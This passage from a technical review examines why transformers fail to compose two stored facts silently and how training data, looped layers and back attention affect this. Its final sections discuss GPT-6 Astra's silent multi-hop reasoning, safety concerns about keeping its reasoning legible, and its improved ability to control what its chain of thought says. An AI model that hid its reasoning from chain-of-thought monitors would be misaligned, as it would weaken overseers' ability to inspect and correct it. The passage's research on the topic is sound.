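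The number of true facts limits how far the ratio can rise. In a large random network of facts, the number of n-hop facts per single fact can't exceed b^(n−1), where b is the average number of facts per entity. For two hops the limit is b, so a collection with two facts per entity can't reach 3.6. Abramov and colleagues therefore used a language model to generate both single and combined facts. They illustrate the effect of adding facts with a chain of three facts about Barack Obama's wife, the year she was born and a film that came out that year, which yields two two-hop facts and a ratio of 0.67. Adding two single facts in the right places raises the number of two-hop facts to six and the ratio to 1.2.

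Surprisingly, the generated facts could help even when they were false. Abramov and colleagues attribute this to the model having to rely on how facts connect. Data is easier to produce when it doesn't have to be true, but a developer would hesitate to train a general-purpose model on false statements about real people.

With the extra data, GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, reached 95 to 100% accuracy on some of the Wikipedia questions. On comparison questions, such as whether two films came out in the same year, it beat GPT-4o. But Wang and colleagues' transformer could already make comparisons with unpractised facts, so high accuracy on comparison questions is weak evidence about the "Imagine" question.

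For questions that do need two lookups in a row, adding combinations works by moving facts into the practised group. It is much less likely to help with facts that remain outside that group, since a higher ratio didn't help with those in Wang and colleagues' artificial world.

### Repeating names and moving facts

Two other methods add no combined questions about the held-out facts. One is the identity bridge from Lin and colleagues, which adds training examples such as "John Lennon → John Lennon". These examples push the model toward representing an entity the same way whether it is an answer or an input.

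Lin and colleagues' proof explains why their one-layer model learns to link "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono. The model's scores form a table W, with a row for each input token and a column for each possible answer. Training moves the model towards the table that fits the data with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. Roughly, this sum is smaller when the rows share a few patterns, so the row for "Imagine" takes on the pattern already in the row for "John Lennon".

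The method works on facts that the model has never composed, but probably through this direct link. The evidence also comes from simple worlds, as Lin and colleagues' experiments used at most nine first relations and only one second relation. Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples in a world where any of 20 relations could appear at either hop, again without combined questions, and the model got every two-hop question wrong. The two worlds differ in other ways, so this is not an exact replication, but the result fits the decline Lin and colleagues saw as they added relations.

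The model also doesn't learn a general rule that a name refers to the same thing in both roles. When Lin and colleagues kept the identity examples for only a fraction of the bridge entities, accuracy on two-hop questions closely matched that fraction.

Venuto and Venuto's own method repeats every single fact with its relation in the second-hop position, which is the third token. A meaningless blank fills the gap at the start:

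Imagine, performer, spouse → Yoko Ono

blank, John Lennon, spouse → Yoko Ono

This repaired even the hardest of the four cases in Ye and colleagues' division, where neither fact has been composed.

Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the training data to see what the model needed:

- When only the held-out facts appeared in the new position, and the practised facts did not, the model couldn't compose the held-out ones.
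- When only some of the held-out facts appeared there, it succeeded on only part of the test.
- When they removed all the combined questions, it failed even on facts that had previously been easy.

The first of these results is a problem for a simple version of the storage explanation. In the new format, "John Lennon" is still an input token, so the lower layers could retrieve Yoko Ono as they do for a single fact. Moving the relation doesn't force the model to store a second copy higher up. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts act as a link, because the model already uses them as second hops and seeing them in the new format too may teach it to process everything in that format the same way. They measured accuracy but did not trace where the model stored the facts, so this remains a hypothesis.

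The repair was also less complete in a larger world. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the held-out facts started to rise much later and had not reached 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to close this gap, but they lacked the computing power to check. If only some of the held-out facts appeared in the new position, the model failed on them altogether.

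It is also unclear how the method would work in ordinary English, where the second relation has no fixed position that a developer could move the facts to. None of the extra natural-language training text that Karmim and colleagues tried had a comparable effect.

### Removing the written steps gradually

Since models can compose facts in writing, a developer could train a model to answer with a full chain of thought, then gradually delete the chain. At each stage, the developer deletes a small part and trains the model to do that part silently before deleting more. For the "Imagine" question, the last stage would delete "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and leave only the answer. This should be easier than learning to answer directly from the start, because each stage requires only one new silent step.

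Balesni and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Deng, Choi and Shieber as a particularly successful example. The method removed steps from the reasoning chain for arithmetic problems until only a small fraction was left. Balesni and colleagues point out that a network can do some parts of an arithmetic problem in parallel, whereas two-hop questions are strictly sequential.

Arithmetic also avoids the problem of unpractised facts, because multiplying long numbers reuses the same hundred single-digit products, and a model practises each in many calculations. If a fact about John Lennon's spouse never appears in a chain that training shortens, this method does no more than ordinary training to make the upper layers store it. Balesni and colleagues trained models on 450 practice chains, using answers with and without written reasoning, and the models still couldn't answer silently on the other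 chains. However, this training did not remove the written steps gradually.

Later methods kept the gradual schedule but replaced the deleted words with hidden states fed back to the model as input. This gives the model more serial computation, so these methods no longer test what an unchanged transformer can do in one forward pass.

### What it would cost to cover a real corpus

The methods differ in how much they add to the training data and in which facts they reach:

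| Training method | What it needs | Composes facts never composed in training |
|---|---|---|
| More combined questions | several for each fact, and many more for each extra hop | no |
| Curriculum from short to long chains | fewer long questions, plus the short ones | not shown |
| Identity examples | one for each entity | yes, in simple worlds and probably by a shortcut |
| Facts repeated in the second-hop position | one extra copy of each fact, plus combined questions about some facts | yes, in an artificial world |
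| Gradual removal of written steps | written solutions to combined questions | not shown |

The amount of extra data needed to cover a real corpus depends mainly on whether it must grow with the number of facts or with the number of combinations. Suppose a corpus states 100 million facts, and each question takes 15 tokens and needs 30 phrasings, as in Balesni and colleagues' experiment. At Abramov and colleagues' ratios of 3.6 to 18 combined questions per fact, the extra data would be 160 to 810 billion tokens. Developers already train models on trillions of tokens, so they could probably add this much for two hops.

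They could not easily manage it for longer chains. If the requirement grew as it did in Yao and colleagues' larger world, four hops would take between 16 and 81 trillion tokens. A curriculum that worked equally well would reduce this to between 0.8 and 4 trillion, not counting the shorter questions. One extra copy of each fact in 30 phrasings would take only 45 billion tokens, if Venuto and Venuto's method could be adapted to ordinary text.

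These rough figures may be too low because they count each example only once. Repeating even the smaller two-hop set 50 times, to match the extra training that Wang and colleagues' transformer needed, would take about 8 trillion tokens.

The need for extra storage is a smaller drawback. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compared how much transformers of different sizes could learn, and found evidence that a model must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions silently, but only once to answer them with a chain of thought.

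Coverage is harder to achieve. Before adding combined questions, a developer has to extract the facts from the corpus and work out which ones connect. Many entities in a real corpus also have too few recorded facts to reach the necessary ratio unless the developer invents more. Whenever the model learns a new fact, it would need further training examples before it could use that fact as a second hop.

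## Does reusing the same layers repair it in controlled experiments?

Reusing the same layers repairs the failure in some controlled experiments but not in others. Looped transformers have learned to compose facts that appeared in the training data only as single statements, while an ordinary transformer of the same depth failed on the same data. The looped models do much worse when the data include only a few composed questions for each fact. An ordinary transformer with as many layers as a plain looped one, counting each repeat, could compute everything the looped one computes, so looping mainly changes which solution training finds.

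### One block, several passes

When a looped transformer repeats its block of layers, the hidden states that come out at the top go back in at the bottom. Kohli and colleagues write this as

state(r+1) = f( state(r) )

where f is the whole block and r counts the passes. The first pass starts from the token embeddings, and the output step reads the answer after the last pass. If the block has L layers and runs R times, the effective depth is L × R. Four layers applied twice give an effective depth of eight, with the weights of only four layers.

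Suppose such a model receives the three tokens "Imagine, performer, spouse" and makes two passes:

1. In the first pass, attention at "performer" brings in "Imagine", and the feed-forward networks retrieve John Lennon. The state at "spouse" keeps the relation, since the model hasn't yet found the person it applies to.
2. In the second pass, the state for John Lennon enters the bottom layer at the position just before "spouse". Attention at "spouse" brings it in, and the feed-forward networks retrieve Yoko Ono.
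3. The output step turns the state at "spouse" into her name.

The second pass uses the same weights that answer the single question "John Lennon, spouse", so the second hop can use the stored fact without needing a second copy. It also matters less which layer holds which fact, because the next pass starts again at the first layer.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) note in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* that looped and ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters can memorise about the same amount.

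A single lookup can also take more than one pass. Massoli and colleagues trained looped models on invented biographies and measured how much of each fact they could read from the hidden states after each pass. In a model with four passes and 20,000 memorised people, 95% of the information readable at the end was readable after about two passes. With 100,000 people, reaching 95% took nearly all four. This delay came partly from the training, which rewarded the right answer only after the last pass. When the researchers trained the models to answer after every pass, with a separate output step for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first.

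### Two hops, with and without the loop

Kohli and colleagues tested looping in an invented world the same size as Wang and colleagues', with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. They withheld the same 5% of facts from composition. The training data included 273,600 composed questions, about seven for each of the remaining facts. Each model applied a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times.

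With one pass, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it never learned to compose the held-out facts. With two passes, it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs (complete runs through the training data), and with four passes, after about 2,000. At the batch size used, that is roughly 4.3 million training steps for two passes and 1.2 million for four. The four-pass model also needed less elapsed time, even though each of its epochs takes more computation.

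The four-pass model improved in three stages:

- It memorised the training questions, which took about a hundred epochs.
- Much later, it began to answer new combinations of familiar facts.
- Once it was nearly perfect at those, it began to compose facts that it had never composed.

Kohli and colleagues used the logit lens on the two-pass model to see what changed during training. During memorisation, the model gave the right answers, but they couldn't reliably read the bridge entity from its hidden states. The bridge entity became readable in the next stage, and the answer then appeared at a greater effective depth. The same sequence appeared for the held-out facts only in the last stage.

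The most important comparison is with an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation as four layers applied twice. It has twice as many layer weights, so any difference in storage favours it. It learned new combinations of familiar facts but never composed the held-out facts, however long it trained. Depth alone therefore can't explain why the looped model succeeded. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. had also found that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of the model helped.

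The control may have had a second problem besides the missing copies. For familiar facts, the bridge entity was readable by about layer 5, but for held-out facts it was readable only from about layer 7, which left few layers for another lookup. Wang and colleagues had found the bridge entity at layer 5 even in questions their model got wrong, so this delay doesn't occur in every ordinary transformer.

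### Why a plain loop can still fail

Fu and colleagues gave a plain looped transformer a stricter test, and it did badly. They trained it on single facts from two worlds but on composed questions from only one, a design Zhang and Chen later adopted. After 3,000 epochs, the two-pass model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions in the world that supplied the composed training questions and 8.3% in the other.

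The model had learned a two-step method. After one pass, it could answer every single-fact question but only 8.8% of the composed training questions. After two passes, it answered all of them. So it was no longer simply recalling memorised answers in the first pass, as it had early in training.

It also found the bridge entity. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the right entity a probability of almost exactly 1 in both worlds. But the hidden state was not very similar to the embedding of the entity's name, which is what the block receives when the name is in the prompt. Their cosine similarity was 0.33 in the familiar world and 0.27 in the other world.

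These two measurements are compatible. To name John Lennon, the output step only needs a state that points towards his embedding more than towards any other. The rest of the state can contain unrelated information, which hardly affects the output but does affect the next pass. For entities in the unfamiliar world, training had never required the block to use such a state as input.

Fu and colleagues checked this by changing the state between the passes, without any further training:

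new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the most probable name

With α at 0.1, accuracy in the unfamiliar world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, it was close to 100% in both worlds. The model had therefore stored the facts it needed, and the form of the bridge entity was the main obstacle. The correction didn't require the right bridge entity as an input, since it used the name to which the model assigned the highest probability.

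Their looped design, DiscoLoop, builds this correction into the network. It passes on the usual hidden state and adds a second channel with an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them:

next input = state + α × normalised average embedding

If the model assigns all its probability to John Lennon, the average is his embedding. The hidden state keeps any other information the next pass may need.

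DiscoLoop passed 80% in both worlds soon after 500 epochs and was nearly perfect in both by the end of training. On questions in simple English, it reached about 95% in the unfamiliar world. One of the two question formats resembled "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?", which names the second relation first. The plain loop reached about 90% on English questions in the familiar world but failed in the unfamiliar one.

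DiscoLoop's advantage over the plain loop grew with a third hop. With three passes, DiscoLoop answered about 65% of three-hop questions in the unfamiliar world, while the plain loop stayed near zero. A mismatch at each bridge entity would have this effect, because each additional hop requires another bridge entity in a form the next pass can use.

### Why the experiments disagree

Kohli and colleagues' plain loop succeeded on held-out facts, while Fu and colleagues' mostly failed. One reason may be that Kohli and colleagues withheld only individual facts, so their model could learn from other training questions to use the hidden states of the same bridge entities. Fu and colleagues withheld whole entities, so their model could not learn to use those entities' hidden states in this way.

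Kohli and colleagues also provided more practice, with about seven composed questions per practised fact compared with two in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and Chen report that a plain loop can generalise to unfamiliar entities when it has many more composed questions per fact than Fu and colleagues used. Looping may therefore reduce the need for special training data but still require many composed examples.

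Zhang and Chen repeated the two-world test with short sentences such as "Imagine's performer's spouse is Yoko Ono". The plain loop, an ordinary eight-layer transformer and DiscoLoop all scored at most 1.2% on unfamiliar entities. They propose that a looped model needs three things to succeed:

- Both hops use the computation that answers single facts.
- The bridge entity enters the second hop as its token embedding.
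- The position that gives the answer can't copy an answer decoded after the first pass.

An ordinary transformer lacks the shared computation, and a plain loop doesn't pass the embedding to the next pass. Zhang and Chen identify copying as the problem in DiscoLoop. Given "John Lennon's spouse is", the first pass can find Yoko Ono. DiscoLoop then feeds her embedding back to the answer position, so the second pass only needs to copy it, and the example no longer trains that pass to look up a fact. When Zhang and Chen removed this feedback at the answer position, DiscoLoop reached 97% and 100% in two runs on the shorter symbolic questions.

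They also built their own looped models, called Baton, which put the decoded bridge entity in a separate slot. The best variant stayed at least 96% accurate on unfamiliar entities when they trained it to predict only the answer. When they trained it to predict every token, its peak accuracy averaged 78%, and its final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86% across runs.

Another Baton variant's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to zero under the same change. After "Imagine's performer's", the next word is a relation such as "spouse", so training on every token pushes the state at that position to predict a relation. In this variant, the same state must also encode John Lennon. Removing that one prediction target raised peak accuracy to 81–98%, but accuracy later fell to 13% or less.

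This seriously qualifies the positive results, because Kohli et al. and Fu et al. trained their small models to predict only the final answer. Reusing layers does not by itself keep predictions other than the final answer from interfering with composition.

### Letting lower layers read higher ones

Looping sends every hidden state through the block again. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) proposed a more selective connection that they could add to an already trained model. They had noticed that models often answer a two-hop question with the bridge entity. One of their prompts, "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", should lead to Leopold. The likely mistakes are Maria, his mother (the bridge entity), and Constanze, his own wife.

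They examined how Llama 2 7B ranked the possible answers to 568 questions of this kind. The correct answer came first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4% and the first person's own relative in 5.3%. In the upper layers, the state at "mother" already favors "Maria" as the next word. When the last position reads this state in these layers, both Maria and Leopold become more probable, and Maria often ranks above Leopold.

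Back attention lets a lower layer read that state. The model first runs as usual and keeps its hidden states. A lower layer then attends to the states from all the layers above it, at every position, and adds the result to its own input. The model recomputes its answer from this changed input. In the Mozart example, the sixth layer at the last position mainly read states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother".

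Yu and colleagues trained these new connections while leaving the original weights frozen. The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions from the collection that Biran and colleagues had built:

| Model | Original | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |

The new connections are only 0.002% of the parameters of Llama 3 8B, so they are unlikely to store many new facts. But the table compares fine-tuned models with the originals, so part of the gain may come from learning the question format. A model fine-tuned on the same questions without back attention would be a better comparison.

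A small experiment with arithmetic did include trained controls. The models memorised sums of two numbers and had to learn sums of three. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer one 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. Back attention runs the layer a second time, so the two-layer model is the fairer comparison. By that comparison, back attention seems to help about as much as a second layer, with 56.7% of the two-layer model's parameters.

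### The same computation without the loop

Anything a plain looped transformer computes, an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth can compute too. For two passes, the two networks are

looped: f( f(x) )

ordinary: f₂( f₁(x) )

In an ordinary network, f₁ and f₂ can be different or identical. A block of L layers applied R times is thus a special case of an ordinary transformer with L × R layers. At equal effective depth, looping adds no expressive power and, if anything, removes some, because every pass must use the same weights.

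In Kohli and colleagues' experiment, the loop adds nothing between passes, so we could copy the trained four-layer block into layers 1 to 4 of the eight-layer control and again into layers 5 to 8. The control would then compose the held-out facts exactly as well as the looped model. Weights that work therefore exist for the ordinary transformer, but the training run didn't find them, which makes this a failure of learnability rather than expressivity.

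DiscoLoop and back attention add operations that an ordinary transformer doesn't have, so the argument changes slightly for them. The fair comparison is with an unshared network that has the same extra operations. If we hold the number of weights equal, applying four layers twice allows longer computations than applying them once. But the earlier two-layer construction showed that even a single pass through four layers is deep enough for two hops.

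Looping helps training because changing one pass automatically changes all of them. As a result, the model can access stored knowledge at every pass, which *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists among the biases that looping brings to learning. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reports that non-looped models stopped improving after learning simple patterns, while looped models went on to learn complex ones.

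Someone who blames the architecture can reasonably reply that what a network tends to learn is also a property of its architecture. A proof that suitable weights exist is little use to developers if training never reaches those weights. Kohli and colleagues gave the looped model and the eight-layer control the same data, and the control had more weights and as much computation, so the difference in results must come from sharing the layers, which is an architectural choice.

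This reply shows that the architecture is one cause of the failure, but not that the ordinary transformer can't learn the task. The architecture's learning bias interacts with the data and the training method. Sharing layers isn't necessary for systematic generalisation, because Zhang and colleagues repaired unshared transformers by changing only the training, as did Venuto and Venuto. Nor is it sufficient, because plain looped models failed in Zhang and Chen's experiments.

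### Longer chains and extra passes

The special-case argument compares networks whose depth is fixed. A looped model can run its block more times after training than during it, while an ordinary transformer has no more layers to use. For any given number of passes, some deeper ordinary transformer could do the same computation, but no single one can match a looped model that uses more passes for longer problems. The theorems that limit transformers with a fixed number of layers to TC0 don't apply to such a model.

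Extra passes help only if the block has learned a step it can keep repeating. Kohli and colleagues tested this in a smaller world with 200 entities and 10 relations. They gave the model 15,000 training questions for each chain length, starting with two hops, and added the next length only once the model answered more than 95% of unseen questions at the current one.

In an earlier version of this test, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops still did well at 80, but this result was misleading. When Kohli and colleagues replaced individual hidden states in a 60-hop question, they found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. When relations are assigned at random, several entities can lead to the same one, so the number of possible endpoints shrinks with every step. They then made each relation lead from every entity to a different one, so that a model could no longer guess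 the end of the chain without following it.

In the corrected world, models trained with more passes generally learned longer chains and could extend them further:

| Passes during training | Longest chain learned | Longest chain with extra passes | Same, after training on at most 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops | 19 hops |
| varied from 2 to 8 | 22 hops | over 24 hops | 19 hops |

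In the last row, the number of passes varied randomly between training batches. The last column separates the effect of extra passes from that of longer training chains. On the same training chains, varying the passes was no better than always using eight, so the main advantage of varying them was that the model could learn longer chains. Models trained with four passes or fewer gained nothing from extra passes, and every model failed on longer chains if it used only as many passes as in training.

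The model with varied passes needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then fewer than about 8,000 for each further hop up to 19. This suggests that the hard part was learning a reusable operation. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an ordinary transformer needed more training questions for each extra hop, even when short chains came first. The two experiments used different numbers of entities and relations, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

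Kohli and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers on the new task. The deeper ones learned longer chains, but looped models of the same effective depth learned even longer ones, and none of the ordinary transformers generalized to chains longer than those it had learned. By the special-case argument, the 24-layer transformer could have implemented the same method as four layers applied six times.

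Massoli and colleagues independently tested the released models and confirmed that the models follow the chain, with the bridge entities becoming readable in the right order. When the researchers changed the part of a hidden state that encoded one entity in a ten-hop question, the later entities and the final answer changed to match. When they inserted a state that encoded the same entity but came from a different earlier relation, and kept the remaining relations the same, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

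The model trained with six passes reached 80% accuracy on six-hop questions after four passes and on twelve-hop questions after six, so a four-layer block can complete more than one hop per pass.

These long chains all use facts that appeared in composed training questions. The results therefore show that a looped model can repeat a learned step more times than it practised, but not whether it can follow long chains of never-composed facts. The results also depended on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues set some of these to zero so that each pass initially left the states unchanged. With the usual random starting weights, one of five runs of a five-pass model gained nothing from extra passes, one gained without any later decline, and three gained to varying degrees but got worse when the passes continued.

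### When more passes make the answer worse

A looped model can find the right answer and then lose it. Kohli and colleagues call this overthinking, a term from earlier work on recurrent networks. They tracked the margin by which the correct answer beat its strongest rival:

margin = score of the correct answer − score of the best wrong answer

For every chain length, the margin rose with more passes, peaked and then fell. The peak was lower for longer chains, so additional passes could more easily turn a right answer into a wrong one. The margin fell more slowly in the model trained with a varying number of passes, but after about 15 passes even this model stopped improving on chains longer than those it had learned.

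*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports the same pattern in another recurrent model, TRM, whose accuracy peaks and then falls as the number of passes grows. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, which was to feed the original input back in at every pass. Kohli and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem for stored facts.

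Another approach is to train the model to settle on a fixed point, which is a state that another pass leaves unchanged. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that a model can safely run for any number of passes only if it has fixed points that attract nearby states, differ according to the input, and survive small changes to the weights. The paper supports this with experiments on small looped transformers trained on chess, sudoku and running sums.

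To answer a multi-hop question, such a model has to keep changing its state while there are facts left to look up, but stop changing it once it has the answer. If the state settles too early, the model would stop at a bridge entity. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) therefore treats holding a correct answer as a separate ability from finding it.

A stopping rule can avoid some of the damage. The simplest rule stops when another pass hardly changes the model's predicted probabilities, but Kohli and colleagues found that this often stopped too early, because the probabilities can stay nearly the same while the model is still undecided between many answers. They also required the model to be fairly confident, which made the number of passes follow the length of the chain more closely. This works well when the model becomes confident at some point, but on very long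 chains it never does, so there may be no good moment to stop.

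## Do looped models compose facts better at the scale of real language models?

Looped language models with billions of parameters seem to use their knowledge better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters. It is less clear whether they compose stored facts better, because most tests at this scale measure reasoning in general and give the looped model more computation than the ordinary one. The most striking recent gains in silent multi-hop reasoning come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which press reports describe as partly looped. But OpenAI has confirmed little about Astra's design, and the model differs from earlier ones in other ways.

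### Equal depth, fewer weights

The fairest test of layer sharing compares a looped model with an ordinary one of the same effective depth, as Kohli and colleagues did in their invented world. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, made this kind of comparison with language models. They applied a block of four layers between one and twelve times, which gives effective depths from 4 to 48. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of effective depth:

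accuracy ≈ a + b × log(effective depth)

Here a and b depend on the task. By this formula, every doubling of depth adds the same amount, so going from one pass to two helps as much as going from six to twelve.

Ordinary models also improve as they get deeper, so we can compare extra passes with extra layers. On simple tasks called reasoning primitives, extra passes helped 1.19 times as much as extra layers. Unlike extra layers, extra passes add no weights, so this advantage can't come from storage. Extra passes may help less on other tasks. Summarising this and related work, *Loop the Loopies!* says only that looped models approach deeper unshared models on reasoning tasks.

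The ordinary model has an advantage in memorising facts. A four-layer block applied six times has the same effective depth as a 24-layer transformer but only a sixth of its layer weights. If both store the same number of facts per parameter, the looped model's layers can hold about a sixth as many. This matters for the "Imagine" question too, since a model must have stored both facts before it can combine them.

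Saunshi and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary model with a penalty that pulls the weights of different layers towards each other without making them identical. The layers keep their separate storage, but the model has some of the looped model's tendency to reuse the same operations. For fact composition, the penalty might encourage the second copies of facts that Wang and colleagues found missing, because similar layers would tend to hold some of the same facts.

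An older training method called stacking may work similarly. It builds a deep network by copying the layers of a shallower one and then training further. Saunshi and others had earlier found that stacking improved reasoning, and they suspected this was because it resembles looping.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* also proves that a looped model can imitate a written chain of thought. A chain of thought is a kind of loop, since the model runs once for each new token. A looped model can imitate this by updating only the position where the next thought belongs on each pass. Without this restriction, it can update many positions at once. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

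### Storing knowledge and using it

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes Ouro, a family of looped language models. The two models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, make four passes, and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Part of the training objective teaches them how many passes to use. Zhu and colleagues report that the Ouro models match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of benchmarks.

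Zhu and colleagues then ran controlled experiments to find the source of Ouro's advantage. They concluded that it came from better knowledge manipulation, the ability to do more with stored information than repeat it, and not from greater knowledge capacity, the amount of information a model can store per parameter. For example, a model needs capacity to store the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and manipulation to use that fact to find his spouse.

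The storage explanation predicts this. Looping doesn't create room for more facts, but it lets a model reach each fact again on the next pass. Ouro also learned from ordinary text, so the trouble Zhang and Chen had training small looped models to predict every token doesn't cancel all the benefits of looping.

The result is only indirect evidence about the "Imagine" question. Knowledge manipulation covers many operations, and a model could score better on average across benchmarks without being able to compose facts it has never composed.

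Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model from Geiping and colleagues, goes much deeper, using 32 passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 essay, reports that Huginn can also make effective use of 64 passes when it answers. This doesn't show that each pass looks up another fact, since a model could use the extra passes to refine a single guess.

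### What the extra passes cost

Comparing models by parameter count flatters looped ones. If a model runs all its layers N times, training it takes about N times as much computation as training an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. *Loop the Loopies!* argues that the proper opponent is therefore a model with about N times the parameters:

| Looped model | Parameters | Passes | Ordinary model with similar computation |
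|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, smaller | 1.4 billion | 4 | 5.6 billion |
| Ouro, larger | 2.6 billion | 4 | 10.4 billion |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 | 112 billion |

The larger Ouro matches models with up to 4.6 times as many parameters, but a 12-billion-parameter model uses only about 15% more computation per token than it does. Comparing models by computation per token therefore removes most of Ouro's apparent advantage, although a full comparison would also have to count the tokens each model trained on.

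*Loop the Loopies!* reports that adding parameters usually improves a model more than adding passes when the training budget is fixed. It cites scaling studies including Parcae, a 2026 project on stable looped language models. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore have little reason to loop a model. But looping could still be a good way to learn composition, because a larger ordinary model may do better on average by knowing more and still be worse at combining two facts that it knows.

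The team behind *Loop the Loopies!* tried to make looping competitive at equal cost. They started with an ordinary design of 48 layers and a width of 2,048, then changed it in three steps:

1. They kept only 24 layers and ran each one twice. The amount of computation stayed the same, but the memory for intermediate results during training fell by about half.
2. They used the free memory to process larger batches on each device, which made training faster.
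3. They spent the time saved on a bigger model, with 27 layers and a width of 2,304.

Computation grows with the number of layer runs and with the square of the width, so the final model does

(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

times as much computation per token as the original design, in about the same training time. This model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, of which it uses 2 billion for any one token. The team reports that it substantially outperforms an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model trained for the same time. Loopie has fewer parameters, so it didn't win by storing more. But it is wider and does 42% more computation, so its victory can't be credited to layer sharing alone.

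### The order of the passes

Loopie also repeats its layers in a different order from Ouro and Huginn, and the order matters for composing facts. With three layers and two passes, the two schemes are

whole model repeated: 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 → 2 → 3

each layer repeated: 1 → 1 → 2 → 2 → 3 → 3

In the earlier example, the model stores the fact about the performer in layer 20 and the fact about the spouse in layer 10. If the whole model repeats, it finds John Lennon in the first pass and can look up his spouse when it reaches layer 10 again in the second. If each layer repeats separately, layer 10 finishes both of its runs before layer 20 finds John Lennon, so the model has the same problem as an ordinary transformer. Repeating each layer separately helps only when the two facts share a layer.

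So repeating each layer, the scheme that gave Loopie its best results, should help less with the order of stored facts. On Loopie's smaller version, repeating the whole model gave slightly better benchmark scores at first, but repeating each layer overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. *Loop the Loopies!* suggests one reason. When a 48-layer model repeats as a whole, its third layer runs at effective depths 3 and 51, and the same weights have to handle hidden states that may be very different.

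That demand makes language modelling harder in general, but it is what made looping useful in the small experiments. A layer that has learned to retrieve John Lennon's spouse from both early and late states can be used for either hop. Average benchmark scores can't show whether Loopie gave up some of this ability in exchange for easier training, but a direct comparison of the two schemes on two-hop questions would.

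### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reported that OpenAI used looping in part of Astra. The technology publication The Information had reported this first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded with his statement on X that the company's current models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers also said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details.

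OpenAI's own publications are less specific. The *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, mentions neither looping nor depth. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models. These include tasks where the model must immediately answer with a number, so it can't write out its reasoning in the answer.

The system card mentions architectural changes in connection with another ability, controlling the chain of thought. Astra is much better at this than its predecessors, for example at avoiding certain words when a user asks it to. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain this improvement. It also found that this control is correlated with the ability to work without a chain of thought. But correlated abilities can have different causes, so OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out looping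 as a cause of better silent reasoning.

Pachocki (2026) comes closest to an explanation in *An Alien Mind*, where he writes that improved pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't verbalise reasoning. This suggests that pretraining is the cause, but he doesn't describe an experiment that separates it from other changes.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks the press may have misunderstood the method. He points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't suppress a written chain of thought. A larger model would have the same effect. He is right about what the networks can compute, but in the controlled experiments, networks with reused layers learned different things from ordinary networks trained on the same data, so the two may not be equivalent in practice.

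Kahn also reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. That is hard to reconcile with *Loop the Loopies!*, which describes matching ordinary models with the same computing power as a difficult goal. Looping reliably saves parameters, but each pass still takes computation.

### Questions with one hop added at a time

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani published an informal test of Astra's silent reasoning on the forum LessWrong. He wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and gave them to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. He ran 22 of the prompts 20 times on each model and the other two 50 times, for 540 samples per model. The prompts told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample.

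Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani selected seven as especially instructive:

| What the prompt asks for | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physicist, starting from the grain used to brew sake | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| A physicist, starting from the flag of the country whose national drink uses that grain | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| An element, starting from Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
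| An element, starting from the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| An element, starting from Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
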